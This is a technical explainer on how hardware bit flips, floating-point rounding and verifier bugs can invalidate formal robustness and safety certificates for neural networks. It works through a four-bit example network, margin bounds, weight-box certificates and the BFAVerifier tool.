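# Sensitivity of Verified Neural Network Properties to Hardware Bit Flips

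## What a neural network proof covers and what a bit flip changes

Neural network verification proves facts about trained neural networks. A verifier might prove that an image classifier gives the same answer for every slightly altered copy of a photograph, or that a collision-avoidance network always advises a turn away from an aircraft approaching from one side. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries, whereas a proof covers every input in a stated region, usually infinitely many. But the proof applies to a network with specific parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A working system stores these in memory chips as binary digits, which radiation, wear, manufacturing defects or an attacker can change. A bit flip changes one digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and a single flip is sometimes enough to make a proved property false for the running network.

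### The network and its certificate

In a feedforward network, each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. Units in the hidden layers then usually apply a rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. The last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed afterward. Let θ be the list of all weights and biases, and f(x; θ) the network's output on input x.

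A property pairs a condition on the input with a condition on the output. For robustness, the input must lie within some distance ε of a reference input x*, and the predicted class must stay the same throughout. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write this compactly by subtracting each rival's score from the score of the predicted class. The task is then to prove that

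f(x; θ) ≥ 0 for every x in the region,

where f now stands for those differences. The gap to the nearest rival is the margin. Safety properties have the same shape with other conditions. A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, include among its properties that the network must advise "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

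A certificate is a proof that a network with fixed weights meets a stated property for every input in a stated region. A verifier is a program that takes the network and the property and returns true, false or unknown. It is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves every true property. Completeness prevents false alarms, according to the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound verifier can report a dangerous network as safe.

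Certificates take a lot of computation because of the ReLUs. Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero. Once these states are fixed, the network is linear and easy to analyse, but n units can have up to 2^n combinations of states to check. The general problem is NP-complete, according to *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), so no known method is fast in every case. The solver in that work, Reluplex, first tried to solve the linear part without the ReLU conditions. This approach was enough to prove various properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 ReLU units.

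Bounding the output takes less computation than finding its exact minimum. *Fast and Complete* (2020) relies on the fact that the property holds if a lower bound on f(x) over the whole region is at least zero. A loose bound may fall below zero even when the property is true. The verifier then has to answer "unknown" or divide the region and try again, but it does not produce a false proof.

Tools of this kind now handle networks of practical size. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmark networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by finding a counterexample.

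A certificate covers only one region of a network's inputs. One of the competition's image classifiers labelled 83.54% of its test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove only 66.04% of the images both correct and robust to changes of 2/255 in each pixel value, and it ran out of time on another 6.58%. Soundness also depends on the quality of the verifier software. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, returned at least one incorrect result or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The organisers eventually want verifiers to output a proof with each positive verdict.

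Even a sound verifier starts from a file of weights, and the theorem it proves assumes the value of every bit in that file. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, or more than 400,000 bits at 32 bits per parameter. The largest network in the competition has over four billion bits.

### How memory holds a weight

The effect of a flip depends on the number format and on the position of the bit. Much neural network software uses 32-bit floating-point numbers. As Malekzadeh, Rohbani and colleagues, in *The Impact of Faults on DNNs*, explain, the format has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. The hardware stores the exponent with 127 added to it, and reads the fraction as the digits after an implicit leading 1. An ordinary weight is therefore

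± 1.fraction × 2^(stored exponent − 127).

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a weight of 0.078125, which is 1.25 × 2^−4. Its stored exponent is 123, or 01111011 in binary. Flipping the first of those eight digits gives 11111011, which is 251, and the true exponent jumps from −4 to 124. Other flips of the same weight are far milder:

| Bit flipped in 0.078125 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.078125 |
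| Top exponent bit | 1.25 × 2^124, about 2.7 × 10^37 |
| Second exponent bit | 1.25 × 2^−68, about 4 × 10^−21 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.0390625 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.109375 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.078125 + 2^−27 |

Any ordinary weight smaller than 1 in size has a 0 in the top exponent bit, and flipping that bit multiplies the weight by 2^128. The same flip turns a weight of exactly zero into 2, and gives a weight between 1 and 2 in size the exponent pattern reserved for infinity and "not a number". Trained weights are mostly small, so multiplication by 2^128 is the usual result. In LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Malekzadeh and colleagues found that the weights ranged from about −0.6 to 0.6 and all had the same three leading exponent bits. They add that the 64-bit and 16-bit formats behave similarly.

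A quantised network stores its weights as small integers, usually of 4 or 8 bits, with a scale factor for each layer. Zhang and colleagues set this factor, or step, to the largest absolute weight or bias in the layer divided by 2^(Q−1) − 1, where Q is the number of bits. The stored integer is the original weight divided by the step and rounded, and the network uses that integer multiplied by the step as its weight.

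The integers are in two's complement, a notation in which the leading bit counts negatively. If the bits are v_Q, …, v_1 from left to right, the integer is

−2^(Q−1)·v_Q + 2^(Q−2)·v_(Q−1) + … + 2·v_2 + v_1.

With four bits, 0111 is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 1111 is −8 + 7 = −1. Flipping the lowest bit changes the integer by 1, while flipping the sign bit changes it by 8. In an 8-bit network, flipping the sign bit changes the integer by 128, so 85 becomes −43.

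Quantisation thus limits how far a single bit flip can shift a weight. In a 4-bit layer, the largest parameter is 7 steps and the worst single flip is 8 steps, so no flip can shift a weight by more than 8/7 of the layer's largest parameter. For 8 bits the ratio is 128/127. Floating-point weights have no comparable limit, and Zhang and colleagues consider floating-point networks so easy to break that demonstrating attacks on them is more useful than trying to prove them safe. A quantised network can still be unsafe, because a shift as large as the largest weight in the layer can be more than a certificate's margin allows.

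### How long a fault lasts and where it strikes

Engineers usually sort hardware faults by duration. Dubrova's *Design of Fault Tolerant Systems* distinguishes permanent faults, which remain until someone corrects them, from transient faults, which appear and vanish within a very short time, and intermittent faults, which recur, as with a weak solder joint. Beam tests cited in *Evaluating and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Recommendation Systems Against Hardware Errors* (2023) showed that cosmic rays and other radiation can cause transient errors in GPU memory. Manufacturing defects and ageing can cause permanent faults. People can also flip bits deliberately, for instance with Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing physically neighbouring rows.

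Calling a bit flip in a stored weight "transient" is misleading, because the memory cell keeps the wrong bit until something rewrites it. A charged particle crosses a chip in an instant, and *ISimDL* (2023) accordingly treats the flip it causes as a transient fault. But a deployed network reads its weights repeatedly and does not normally write them. *A Survey on Impact of Transient Faults on BNN Inference Accelerators* (2020), which covers networks with one-bit weights, notes that training sets the weights once, so a change in one of them can affect accuracy for the rest of the run.

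For certificates, it is therefore better to classify faults by how long the wrong value stays in use. A temporary fault, such as a glitch in a multiplier, corrupts only one computation. A persistent fault is a wrong bit in storage that lasts until the system reloads the weights from a good copy. A permanent fault is a circuit defect that reloading does not fix.

The usual model of a permanent fault is a bit stuck at 0 or 1. Many neural network accelerators contain a systolic array, a grid of small processing elements that hold weights and pass results to their neighbours. *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (2024) describes how a stuck bit in a weight register or link of the array permanently fixes one bit of the floating-point value passing through it. The fault is harmless when the correct bit equals the stuck value, but it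 can corrupt many weights because one register holds different weights as the computation proceeds. In fault-injection experiments on an accelerator design, *On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators* (2018) found that permanent faults caused more errors than transient ones because they were present in every cycle rather than just one. It also found that bits stuck at 1 did more harm than bits stuck at 0.

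*AFarePart* (2025), a method for dividing a network's work among edge accelerators, distinguishes faults in weights from faults in activations, the intermediate values that the network computes for one input. Weight faults come from memory corruption, transmission noise or intentional manipulation. Noisy connections, voltage dips or electromagnetic interference can corrupt activations.

A persistent flip in a weight produces another fixed network, f(x; θ′), and the same verifier can check the same property on it. A flip in an activation or in the arithmetic affects one computation at one moment. In general, no change to the weights can describe such a fault, so a theorem about it must include the fault in the model of the computation.

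Any claim about tolerance needs a fault model that states which faults are covered, for example a flip of any one bit in any one weight. The choice of fault model can determine the result. *AFarePart* flips only the least significant bits of quantised values. In two's complement, flipping the lowest bit changes a weight by one step, while flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128 steps. Good results under the *AFarePart* fault model are therefore not evidence that a network tolerates sign-bit flips.

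Random and deliberate faults also need separate treatment, although they can produce identical bits. The cause of a flip affects its probability, but not whether the property holds after that flip. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) studies random reliability faults and distinguishes them from attacks that target chosen weights.

A network with a wrong weight still runs and returns a class, so the error often goes undetected. Unless error-correcting memory or some other check intervenes, the outcome is silent data corruption, a hardware error that changes a result without warning.

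### A four-bit network, its certificate and its first broken bit

Zhang and colleagues give an example network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two output scores. All biases are zero and each weight takes four bits.

| Unit | Stored integers | Step | Weights in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | −7, −3 | 0.1 | −0.7, −0.3 |
| Hidden unit 2 | 3, 7 | 0.1 | 0.3, 0.7 |
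| Score of class 1 | −7, 0 | 1/7 | −1, 0 |
| Score of class 2 | 6, −1 | 1/7 | 6/7, −1/7 |

The paper gives the last hidden weight as 0.5 in one place and 0.7 in another. The stored integer 7 and the paper's outputs are both consistent with 0.7, and the argument below holds for either value.

The network chooses class 1 at the input (1, 1). We want to prove that it does so for every input (x₁, x₂) with both coordinates between 0.9 and 1.1. Interval arithmetic, which carries lower and upper bounds on each quantity through the network, is enough to prove this.

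1. The sum in hidden unit 1 is −0.7x₁ − 0.3x₂. It lies between −1.1 and −0.9, which is always negative, so the ReLU gives h₁ = 0.
2. The sum in hidden unit 2 is 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂. It lies between 0.9 and 1.1, which is always positive, so the ReLU leaves it alone and h₂ lies between 0.9 and 1.1.
3. The score of class 1 is −h₁ + 0·h₂, which is 0.
4. The score of class 2 is (6/7)h₁ − (1/7)h₂, which reduces to −h₂/7. It lies between −1.1/7 and −0.9/7, or about −0.157 and −0.129.

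The network therefore predicts class 1 on the whole square, with a margin of at least 0.9/7, or about 0.129. This four-line proof is a complete certificate for the infinitely many inputs in the square.

Suppose a fault flips one of the network's 32 stored bits, the sign bit of the last weight. The pattern 1111 becomes 0111, the integer −1 becomes 7, and the weight −1/7 becomes 1. The hidden layer does not change, so h₁ is still 0 and h₂ still lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The score of class 1 is still 0, but the score of class 2 now equals h₂, so class 2 wins on the whole square.

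Every input in the certified region changes class. A bit is critical if flipping it alone violates the property under study, as this one does. The other three bits of the same weight are not critical here, because flipping any one of them changes the weight to −5, −3 or −2, which pushes the score of class 2 further below zero and widens the margin.

The damaged network gives the same answer at every point near (1, 1), so it is still robust there in that sense, but the answer is wrong. The property therefore has to name the class it requires, as the definition in Zhang and colleagues does. A check that only compared the damaged network's answers with one another would not detect the error.

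### A true theorem about another network

After the flip, the certificate is still correct for the original weights θ, which have −1 in the last place. Steps 1 to 4 still prove that f(x; θ) favours class 1 throughout the square. But the machine now holds θ′, which has 7 in that place, and the theorem alone does not show whether f(x; θ′) has the same property. The property may survive a flip, as it does for the three harmless ones, but showing this takes a further argument.

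Even without a hardware fault, a deployed network can differ from the one that was verified. Szász and colleagues argue that it is "a fundamentally different mathematical object". Verifiers generally model networks using exact real numbers, while hardware rounds its results, and the rounding changes with the order of operations. Precision matters too, since 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The researchers built networks with hidden behaviour triggered by a particular precision or order of operations, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the networks' behaviour in deployment.

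Those networks were built with malicious intent. In the four-bit example, the step 1/7 also has no exact binary form, but the rounding errors in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic are millions of times smaller than the margin of 0.129 and cannot change the class. A bit flip creates a different kind of gap because it changes θ itself, so even exact arithmetic would compute the wrong network.

A theorem that covers faults has to range over weights as well as inputs. Zhang and colleagues define a property of this kind, which requires the output condition to hold for every input in the region and every network produced by flipping up to n bits in each of up to m parameters. Ordinary verification is the case where m and n are both zero.

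## How much weight change a certificate can absorb

A robustness certificate limits the effect of a change in the input. Tolerance to weight changes is an independent property, so a network with a large certified radius may not tolerate even small changes to its weights. Only a large enough margin protects a certificate from a weight change, and the margin needed depends on the size of the change and where in the network it happens.

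### Input robustness and weight robustness are independent

For example, a two-class classifier with all-zero weights might have output biases of 127 and 0, stored in hardware as 8-bit integers. Its scores equal these biases for every input, so it always predicts class 1 and is robust at every radius. Flipping the sign bit of the first bias changes 01111111 to 11111111, which is −1. The scores are then −1 and 0, so the network predicts class 2 for every input.

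With biases of 127 and −127 instead, the margin would be 254 steps, and no single flip in either bias could change the class. Both networks are robust at every radius, so one cannot tell from the radius which of them survives a flip.

Surviving every single bit flip does not imply robustness to small input changes either. Consider a network with one input x and one hidden unit h = ReLU(1000x), which has no bias. Class 1 always scores 1, and class 2 scores h − 1. Each parameter takes 8 bits, and the output layer stores 1 as 127 steps. At x = 0 the scores are 1 and −1, a gap of 254 steps. No single flip in a bias closes that gap, and a flip in a weight has no effect because every weight multiplies zero. The prediction at x = 0 therefore survives every single bit flip. But raising x to 0.003 gives h = 3, and class 2 wins by 2 to 1.

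These examples are artificial, but they show that we can't infer fault tolerance from a robustness certificate alone. They don't settle whether training for input robustness also improves fault tolerance in practice, which a later section discusses.

### A bound on the change in margin

Suppose a fault changes one weight by d, and this weight multiplies an activation of size at most u for every input in the certified region. We can trace the resulting error through the network.

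1. The sum in the affected unit changes by at most |d| × u.
2. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the unit's output changes by no more than that.
3. In each later hidden layer, a unit's sum changes by at most the largest incoming change times the sum of the absolute values of that unit's weights. The largest such sum in the layer is the layer's gain.
4. The margin is a difference between two scores. Its gain is the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' output weights.

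Let G be the product of these gains. Then

change in margin ≤ |d| × u × G.

G is 1 for a weight in the output layer, and u is 1 for a bias. The property still holds after the fault if the certificate proves a margin of at least m throughout the region and |d| × u × G is less than m for every rival class.

The gains come from a theorem by Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*. They let every weight in a hidden layer move by up to ε, so the sum in each unit can change by up to ε times the sum of the activations that feed it. This total replaces |d| × u, and the later gains are the same. They used the result mainly in training. Because the bound is a formula, they could add it to the loss to penalise networks that are sensitive to their weights.

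In the four-bit network from the previous section, the certified margin is 0.9/7, or about 0.129. Flipping one bit in a weight of hidden unit 2 changes that weight by at most 0.8. The inputs are at most 1.1, and G is 1/7 because the two scores multiply h₂ by 0 and −1/7. By the bound, the margin therefore changes by at most 0.8 × 1.1 / 7, or about 0.126, which is less than 0.129. The verified property still holds after a flip in any one of the eight bits of that unit's weights. The bound also shows this for the eight bits of the output weights that multiply h₁, since h₁ is 0 throughout the square.

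The bound is too loose to classify the other 16 bits. Checking them by hand shows that 14 are harmless and two are critical. The critical ones are the sign bit flipped in the earlier example and the sign bit of class 1's zero weight on h₂, which turns 0 into −8/7 when flipped. The bound fails to certify the 14 harmless flips because it assumes the worst case at each step. Some of these flips widen the margin, and others change a sum that stays negative, so the ReLU still outputs zero.

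The size of d varies greatly with the kind of flip. Suppose, for example, that the largest weight in a layer is 0.6, u is 1 and G is 10.

| Flip | Change d | Margin needed to guarantee survival |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest bit of an 8-bit weight (1 step) | 0.0047 | above 0.047 |
| Sign bit of an 8-bit weight (128 steps) | 0.605 | above 6.05 |
| Top exponent bit of the 32-bit weight 0.078125 | 2.7 × 10^37 | above 2.7 × 10^38 |

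In any 8-bit layer, the bound requires 128 times as much margin for a sign flip as for a lowest-bit flip. Some networks could conceivably have a margin of 6. The margin in the last row is close to the largest number the 32-bit format can hold, so in practice no certificate can absorb that flip unless the weight's input is zero.

### Certificates for weight boxes

A weight box gives every weight an interval, usually its trained value plus or minus some radius ε. A certificate for the box proves the property for every network inside it, so the certificate still applies to a damaged network if that network lies in the box.

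*Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao et al., 2020) shows how to compute a safe radius. For a fixed input, the method bounds the smallest margin that any network in the box can produce. Finding the exact minimum takes too much computation, so the method encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. These lines coincide with the ReLU when the unit's sum can have only one sign, but otherwise leave a gap that loosens the bound. Combining the lines gives a lower bound on the predicted class's score and an upper bound on each rival's. Both bounds are linear in the perturbed weights, so a simple formula gives their extreme values over the box. Because the bounds only get looser as ε grows, the method can use binary search to find the largest ε that it can prove safe.

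When several layers change together, their errors multiply, and the researchers fall back on looser interval bounds. They tested the method on ten-layer networks and compared the certified radii with the weight changes made by a "fault sneaking" attack, which alters weights so that chosen images are misclassified while most others are not. Results for handwritten digits (MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN) were as follows:

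| Layer | MNIST, certified radius | MNIST, largest change in attack | SVHN, certified radius | SVHN, largest change in attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 0.000004 | 0.023 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 0.000056 | 0.027 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 0.0008 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 0.035 | 0.102 |

The attack's changes were about three to nine times the certified radius in the last layer, and about 21,000 times the radius in layer 7 of the MNIST network. Much of that difference probably comes from the certification method rather than the network, since, as Weng and colleagues note, the linear approximation loosens with every layer it crosses. The attack also didn't search for the smallest harmful change, so the true tolerance could be well below the size of the changes it made.

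The certified radii are far too small for high-order flips. If these layers had weights of up to 0.6, as in the illustration above, one 8-bit step would be 0.0047. The MNIST radius in layer 10 would cover a lowest-bit flip, but the radius in layer 7 would be over 2,000 times too small for one. A sign flip would change a weight by 73 times the layer 10 radius. The method was designed for smaller changes, and its main application was quantisation, where rounding shifts every weight slightly. Keeping those shifts within the certified radius raised the test accuracy of an eight-layer SVHN network by around 10%.

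A better verifier would not solve the problem, because a box wide enough for a sign flip includes a network that gives every input the same scores. An 8-bit sign flip moves a weight by 128 steps, and no weight in the layer is more than 127 steps from zero. If every weight in the layer can move that far, all of them can reach zero, and the scores no longer depend on the input. A certificate for the box can therefore hold only at inputs of one class. If the network has no biases, the scores are all zero and the certificate fails everywhere.

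A single flip changes only one weight, while a box of radius ε lets every weight change by up to ε at once. In the output layer, such a box can reduce the margin by 2ε times the sum of the activations. With 100 equal activations, a margin just large enough for this box also allows a change of 200ε in any one weight. For ε = 0.0083 that is 1.66, more than the sign flip of 0.605. A flip much larger than the certified radius may therefore still be safe. The methods in the next section check each weight's flips separately, so they don't have to allow for changes in all the other weights.

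### Varying the inputs and the weights together

Each certificate from Weng and colleagues covers many networks but only one input. Some methods for Bayesian neural networks cover a region of inputs as well. Training a Bayesian network produces a probability distribution over its weights instead of one value for each weight.

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, bound the probability that a network drawn from a distribution over weights is safe on a whole input region. Their algorithm draws a set of weights, builds a box around it, and propagates the box and the input region through the network together. This needs only a small extension to interval arithmetic, because the minimum and maximum of each product of a weight and an activation are among the four products of their end points. If all the resulting outputs are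 safe, the algorithm adds the box's probability to a running total. The total over non-overlapping boxes is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of safety.

The same calculation works on the four-bit example. Class 1 scores 0, and class 2 scores its last weight times h₂, where h₂ is between 0.9 and 1.1, so the property holds while that weight is below zero. The trained weight is −1/7, so a symmetric box around it must have a radius of less than one step, but flipping its sign bit moves it by eight steps.

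On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, Wicker and colleagues obtained a lower bound of 0.8 from a single box for a network with 125 hidden units, trained with an objective that rewards robustness. The bounds were weaker for deeper networks, and the researchers suspect that wide weight distributions also weakened them. With ordinary training on MNIST, they could prove high probabilities of safety for networks with one hidden layer but struggled with deeper ones, even when each pixel could change by only 0.001.

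The distribution behind a bound of 0.8 describes uncertainty about which weights fit the training data, so the bound does not give the chance of surviving a hardware fault. The method's boxes follow the spread of that distribution, and a bell curve centred on a weight near 0.08 gives essentially no probability to 10^37. An engineer would have to replace the distribution with one that describes memory faults.

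### Rounding breaks some certificates without any fault

Rounding makes the running network differ from the one in the proof even when every stored bit is correct. These differences are tiny compared with those caused by most bit flips, but they can still invalidate a certificate that has almost no margin.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found such cases systematically. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on image classifiers they had trained to be robust. They first dimmed an image until the verifier could only just prove it robust. They then found the altered copy with the smallest margin and added random changes of up to 2 × 10^−7 to its pixels until rounding changed the network's classification. They tried 64 images on each of five software implementations of the same network and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.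 The success rate depended heavily on the implementation, ranging from 6 of 32 images to 25 of 32 for colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset.

Loose verifiers have some accidental protection against false certificates. CROWN, which only bounds the output, could prove 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the dimmed ones, so this attack produced no false certificates from it. Jia and Rinard then designed a network to make CROWN issue a false certificate. In exact arithmetic, one of the network's units always stays just below the point where it would switch on, but rounding can switch it on and change the predicted class. They point out that an attacker could submit such a network to anyone who accepts models based on a verifier's report.

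The backdoors of Szász and colleagues are triggered by the machine rather than the input. One of their detectors adds 512 ones, then 2^24, then −2^24. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding from left to right gives 512. If the machine starts with 2^24, rounding discards each 1 and the answer is 0. The researchers used such detectors to switch a digit classifier between 98.11% accuracy and 0.11%. On one GPU setup, raising the number of images processed together from 1 to 10 switched one network from the bad behaviour to the good.

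They also proved that interval arithmetic safely bounds the rounded result if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order as the deployed machine. If the verifier doesn't know that order, the guarantee can fail, and parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. In their tests, every verifier caught the easiest order-based backdoor and none caught the hardest. None of the eight environments they tried triggered the hardest one, but a sound verifier would have to allow for an environment that did.

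### Certifiers that repair these failures

Ordinary software bugs are part of the problem. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examines an existing certifier that uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the margin can change as the input moves. An input is robust at radius ε if its margin exceeds L × ε. The certifier could badly underestimate L when some weights were small. On a network that exploited this bug, it reported 98.42% of 10,000 MNIST images as both correctly classified and robust, but the researchers found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

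Their replacement is a program with a machine-checked proof that it is correct, given a few standard mathematical facts that they assume. It calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic has no rounding errors. It certified 95.74% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 0.3, almost the same as the unverified program on the same network. But the proof applies to a network that computes with real numbers, and Tobler and colleagues leave closing this gap to future work.

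Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed that certificates proved for exact arithmetic can be false in floating-point arithmetic. For normally trained networks, the false certificates found were at radii of about 2 × 10^−6 or less, too small to be of practical interest. An attacker who controls the weights can produce false certificates at much larger radii. Murray added a constant of one million to each unit in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. This change has almost no effect in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the cancellation leaves large rounding errors. The verified certifier still certified 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3, and a search refuted 24 of those certificates. A similar CIFAR-10 network had 370 refuted certificates.

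Murray's new certifier subtracts the possible rounding error from the margin. It certifies an input only if

margin − L × ε − E > 0,

where E bounds the rounding error at the reference input and across the whole region around it. It also checks that no intermediate number can overflow. The new certifier rejected every false certificate in the experiments. On MNIST the extra caution cost little, with the certified share falling from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, although comparison with a more precise run of the network brought it back to 32.95%.

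Of these two certifiers, only Murray's accounts for rounding error in the network's own execution. Its error bound holds for any order of addition, so it covers the order-based attacks, provided that the machine uses the assumed precision and standard rounding. It does not cover specialised hardware routines that depart from those rules. The proof covers the theory but not the Python program that applies it. Some older verifiers also account for rounding, but Murray found that the leading one lost most of its 32-bit certificates on three of five networks. Jia and Rinard suggest using coarse quantisation instead, with steps so large that the program can round away any numerical error.

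These repairs don't cover bit flips because they all assume the stored weights are correct. Quantised arithmetic can be exact and still use a weight of −1 where the file had 127. In Murray's analysis, rounding has nearly the same effect as a small relative change to each weight. For a unit with 1,000 inputs in 32-bit arithmetic, the bound on that change is about 0.006% of the weight. A flip in any of the last nine fraction bits is that small, but rounding already takes up the full bound, so even these flips are safe only if the certificate has extra margin. A flipped sign bit changes a floating-point weight by 200% of its size, and a flipped top exponent bit usually multiplies it by 2^128.

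Rerunning the certifier on the damaged weights would give a valid result for the damaged network. But these certifiers calculate L once and reuse it for every input. In the network with biases of 127 and 0, L is zero because the output is the same for every input. After the sign flip, the scores are −1 and 0, so class 2 leads by one step. A check based on the stored L then certifies the wrong class as robust.

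## Verifying a network against every permitted bit flip

A weight box contains a continuous range of values for every weight, but a bit flip can turn a stored weight into only a few specific numbers. A verifier can check those numbers one by one or in groups while holding every other weight fixed. It can then prove tolerance even to sign flips, which change a weight far too much for the boxes of the previous section.

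### All 32 flips of the four-bit network

The example's eight four-bit weights allow 32 single-bit flips. Without a fault, h₁ is 0 on the certified square and h₂ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so class 1 scores 0 and class 2 scores −h₂/7. The table shows the integer each flip produces, with each bit labelled by its place value.

| Weight | Stored integer | Flip −8 (sign) | Flip 4 | Flip 2 | Flip 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
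| x₁ to hidden unit 1 | −7 | 1 | −3 | −5 | −8 |
| x₂ to hidden unit 1 | −3 | 5 | −7 | −1 | −4 |
| x₁ to hidden unit 2 | 3 | −5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| x₂ to hidden unit 2 | 7 | −1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| h₁ to class 1 | −7 | 1 | −3 | −5 | −8 |
| h₂ to class 1 | 0 | −8 (critical) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| h₁ to class 2 | 6 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| h₂ to class 2 | −1 | 7 (critical) | −5 | −3 | −2 |

A flip in hidden unit 1 can affect the output only if it makes the unit's sum positive. The flip that comes closest changes a weight from −3 to 5, but the sum's maximum is then −0.7 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.1 = −0.08, so h₁ stays at zero. The eight flips in the output weights that multiply h₁ therefore have no effect either.

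A flip in hidden unit 2 changes h₂, but the network still predicts class 1 as long as h₂ is positive. The worst flip turns 3 into −5, and h₂ can then fall to −0.5 × 1.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.08. The margin shrinks from 0.129 to about 0.011, but the certificate still holds.

The remaining eight flips are in the output weights that multiply h₂. Six of them raise the score of class 1 or lower the score of class 2. The other two are the critical sign flips already identified. The flip from −1 to 7 changes the class of every input in the square, as shown earlier. The flip from 0 to −8 does the same, because the score of class 1 is then −8h₂/7, which is below −h₂/7.

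This count leaves out the biases, which are all zero. Storing the four biases in four bits each adds 16 bits, of which four are critical, all in the output layer. Flipping one of these, the lowest bit of class 2's bias, raises class 2's score to (1 − h₂)/7. This equals class 1's score at the reference input (1, 1) but exceeds it by about 0.007 at (0.95, 0.95). If ties go to class 1, the reference input keeps its class but part of the square does not. Rerunning the network on the reference input after each flip would miss this change, so a check has to cover the whole region.

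### Counting the possible faults

Zhang and colleagues automated this kind of check in a tool called BFAVerifier. It addresses the property defined earlier, with up to n flips in each of up to m parameters. If a network has K parameters of Q bits each, the number of different faults that alter exactly m parameters is

C(K, m) × [C(Q, 1) + C(Q, 2) + … + C(Q, n)]^m,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For the eight weights above, with m = n = 1, this gives 8 × 4 = 32.

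The count grows quickly. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units and five outputs, which makes 13,305 weights and biases. At 8 bits each, the numbers are as follows:

| Parameters altered | Flips allowed in each | Possible faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 106,440 |
| 1 | up to 2 | 478,980 |
| 1 | up to 4 | 2,155,410 |
| 2 | 1 | about 5.7 billion |

The obvious method is to build each damaged network and run an ordinary verifier on it. Zhang and colleagues did this as a baseline with DeepPoly, a sound but incomplete verifier. DeepPoly encloses each ReLU between straight lines, then substitutes these bounds backwards through the layers until it has bounded every score in terms of the inputs alone. Each run is fairly quick, but the method is slow because each property requires two million runs.

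BFAVerifier allows only one parameter to be faulty at a time, so m = 1. It saves computation mainly by treating all the flips of that parameter together.

### One interval for many flips

BFAVerifier works through the parameters in turn:

1. It finds the values that the parameter can take after up to n flips, and encloses the negative and non-negative ones in two separate intervals.
2. For each interval, it runs a modified DeepPoly analysis in which this one parameter can take any value in the interval and the input can be anywhere in the region.
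3. If the analysis fails, it splits the interval at the midpoint, shrinks each half to fit the values that flips can actually produce, and tries again. It continues if necessary until each piece holds a single value.
4. If every piece succeeds, the parameter is safe. Otherwise the parameter goes on a list of undecided ones.

If the list is empty at the end, the network tolerates every permitted bit flip. If not, a slower method examines the parameters on the list.

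The 8-bit integer 85 is 01010101 in binary. One flip can turn it into −43, 21, 69, 81, 84, 87, 93 or 117. A single interval covering these values would run from −43 to 117 and include many values that no flip can produce, such as zero. Splitting by sign gives −43 on its own and an interval from 21 to 117. If verification fails on the second interval, the next split gives 21 to 69 and 81 to 117.

The split by sign also tightens the bounds on each product. When an uncertain weight between a and b multiplies the output of a ReLU and a is at least zero, the product is at least a times the lower line around the ReLU and at most b times the upper line. If the interval crosses zero, a is negative, so both bounds have to use the upper line, multiplied by a for the lower bound and by b for the upper bound, and the analysis loses the information in the lower line. Zhang and colleagues also bound the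 weight and its ReLU as one function, because bounding the ReLU first and multiplying afterwards gives a looser result.

In the four-bit example, the last weight, −1, gives an interval from −5 to −1 and the single value 7. On the interval, the score of class 2 is at most −0.9/7, so one calculation proves three flips harmless. The value 7 fails, and a single value cannot be split further.

Zhang and colleagues measured the saving on 100 weights and up to 100 biases sampled from each layer of 28 networks that classify handwritten digits. The baseline took about 73 GPU hours for the 4-bit networks and 488 for the 8-bit ones, while BFAVerifier's first stage took about 14 and 15. The baseline is slower at 8 bits because each parameter has up to 162 faulty values instead of 15. The number of intervals barely changes, so the first stage takes about as long as it does at 4 bits.

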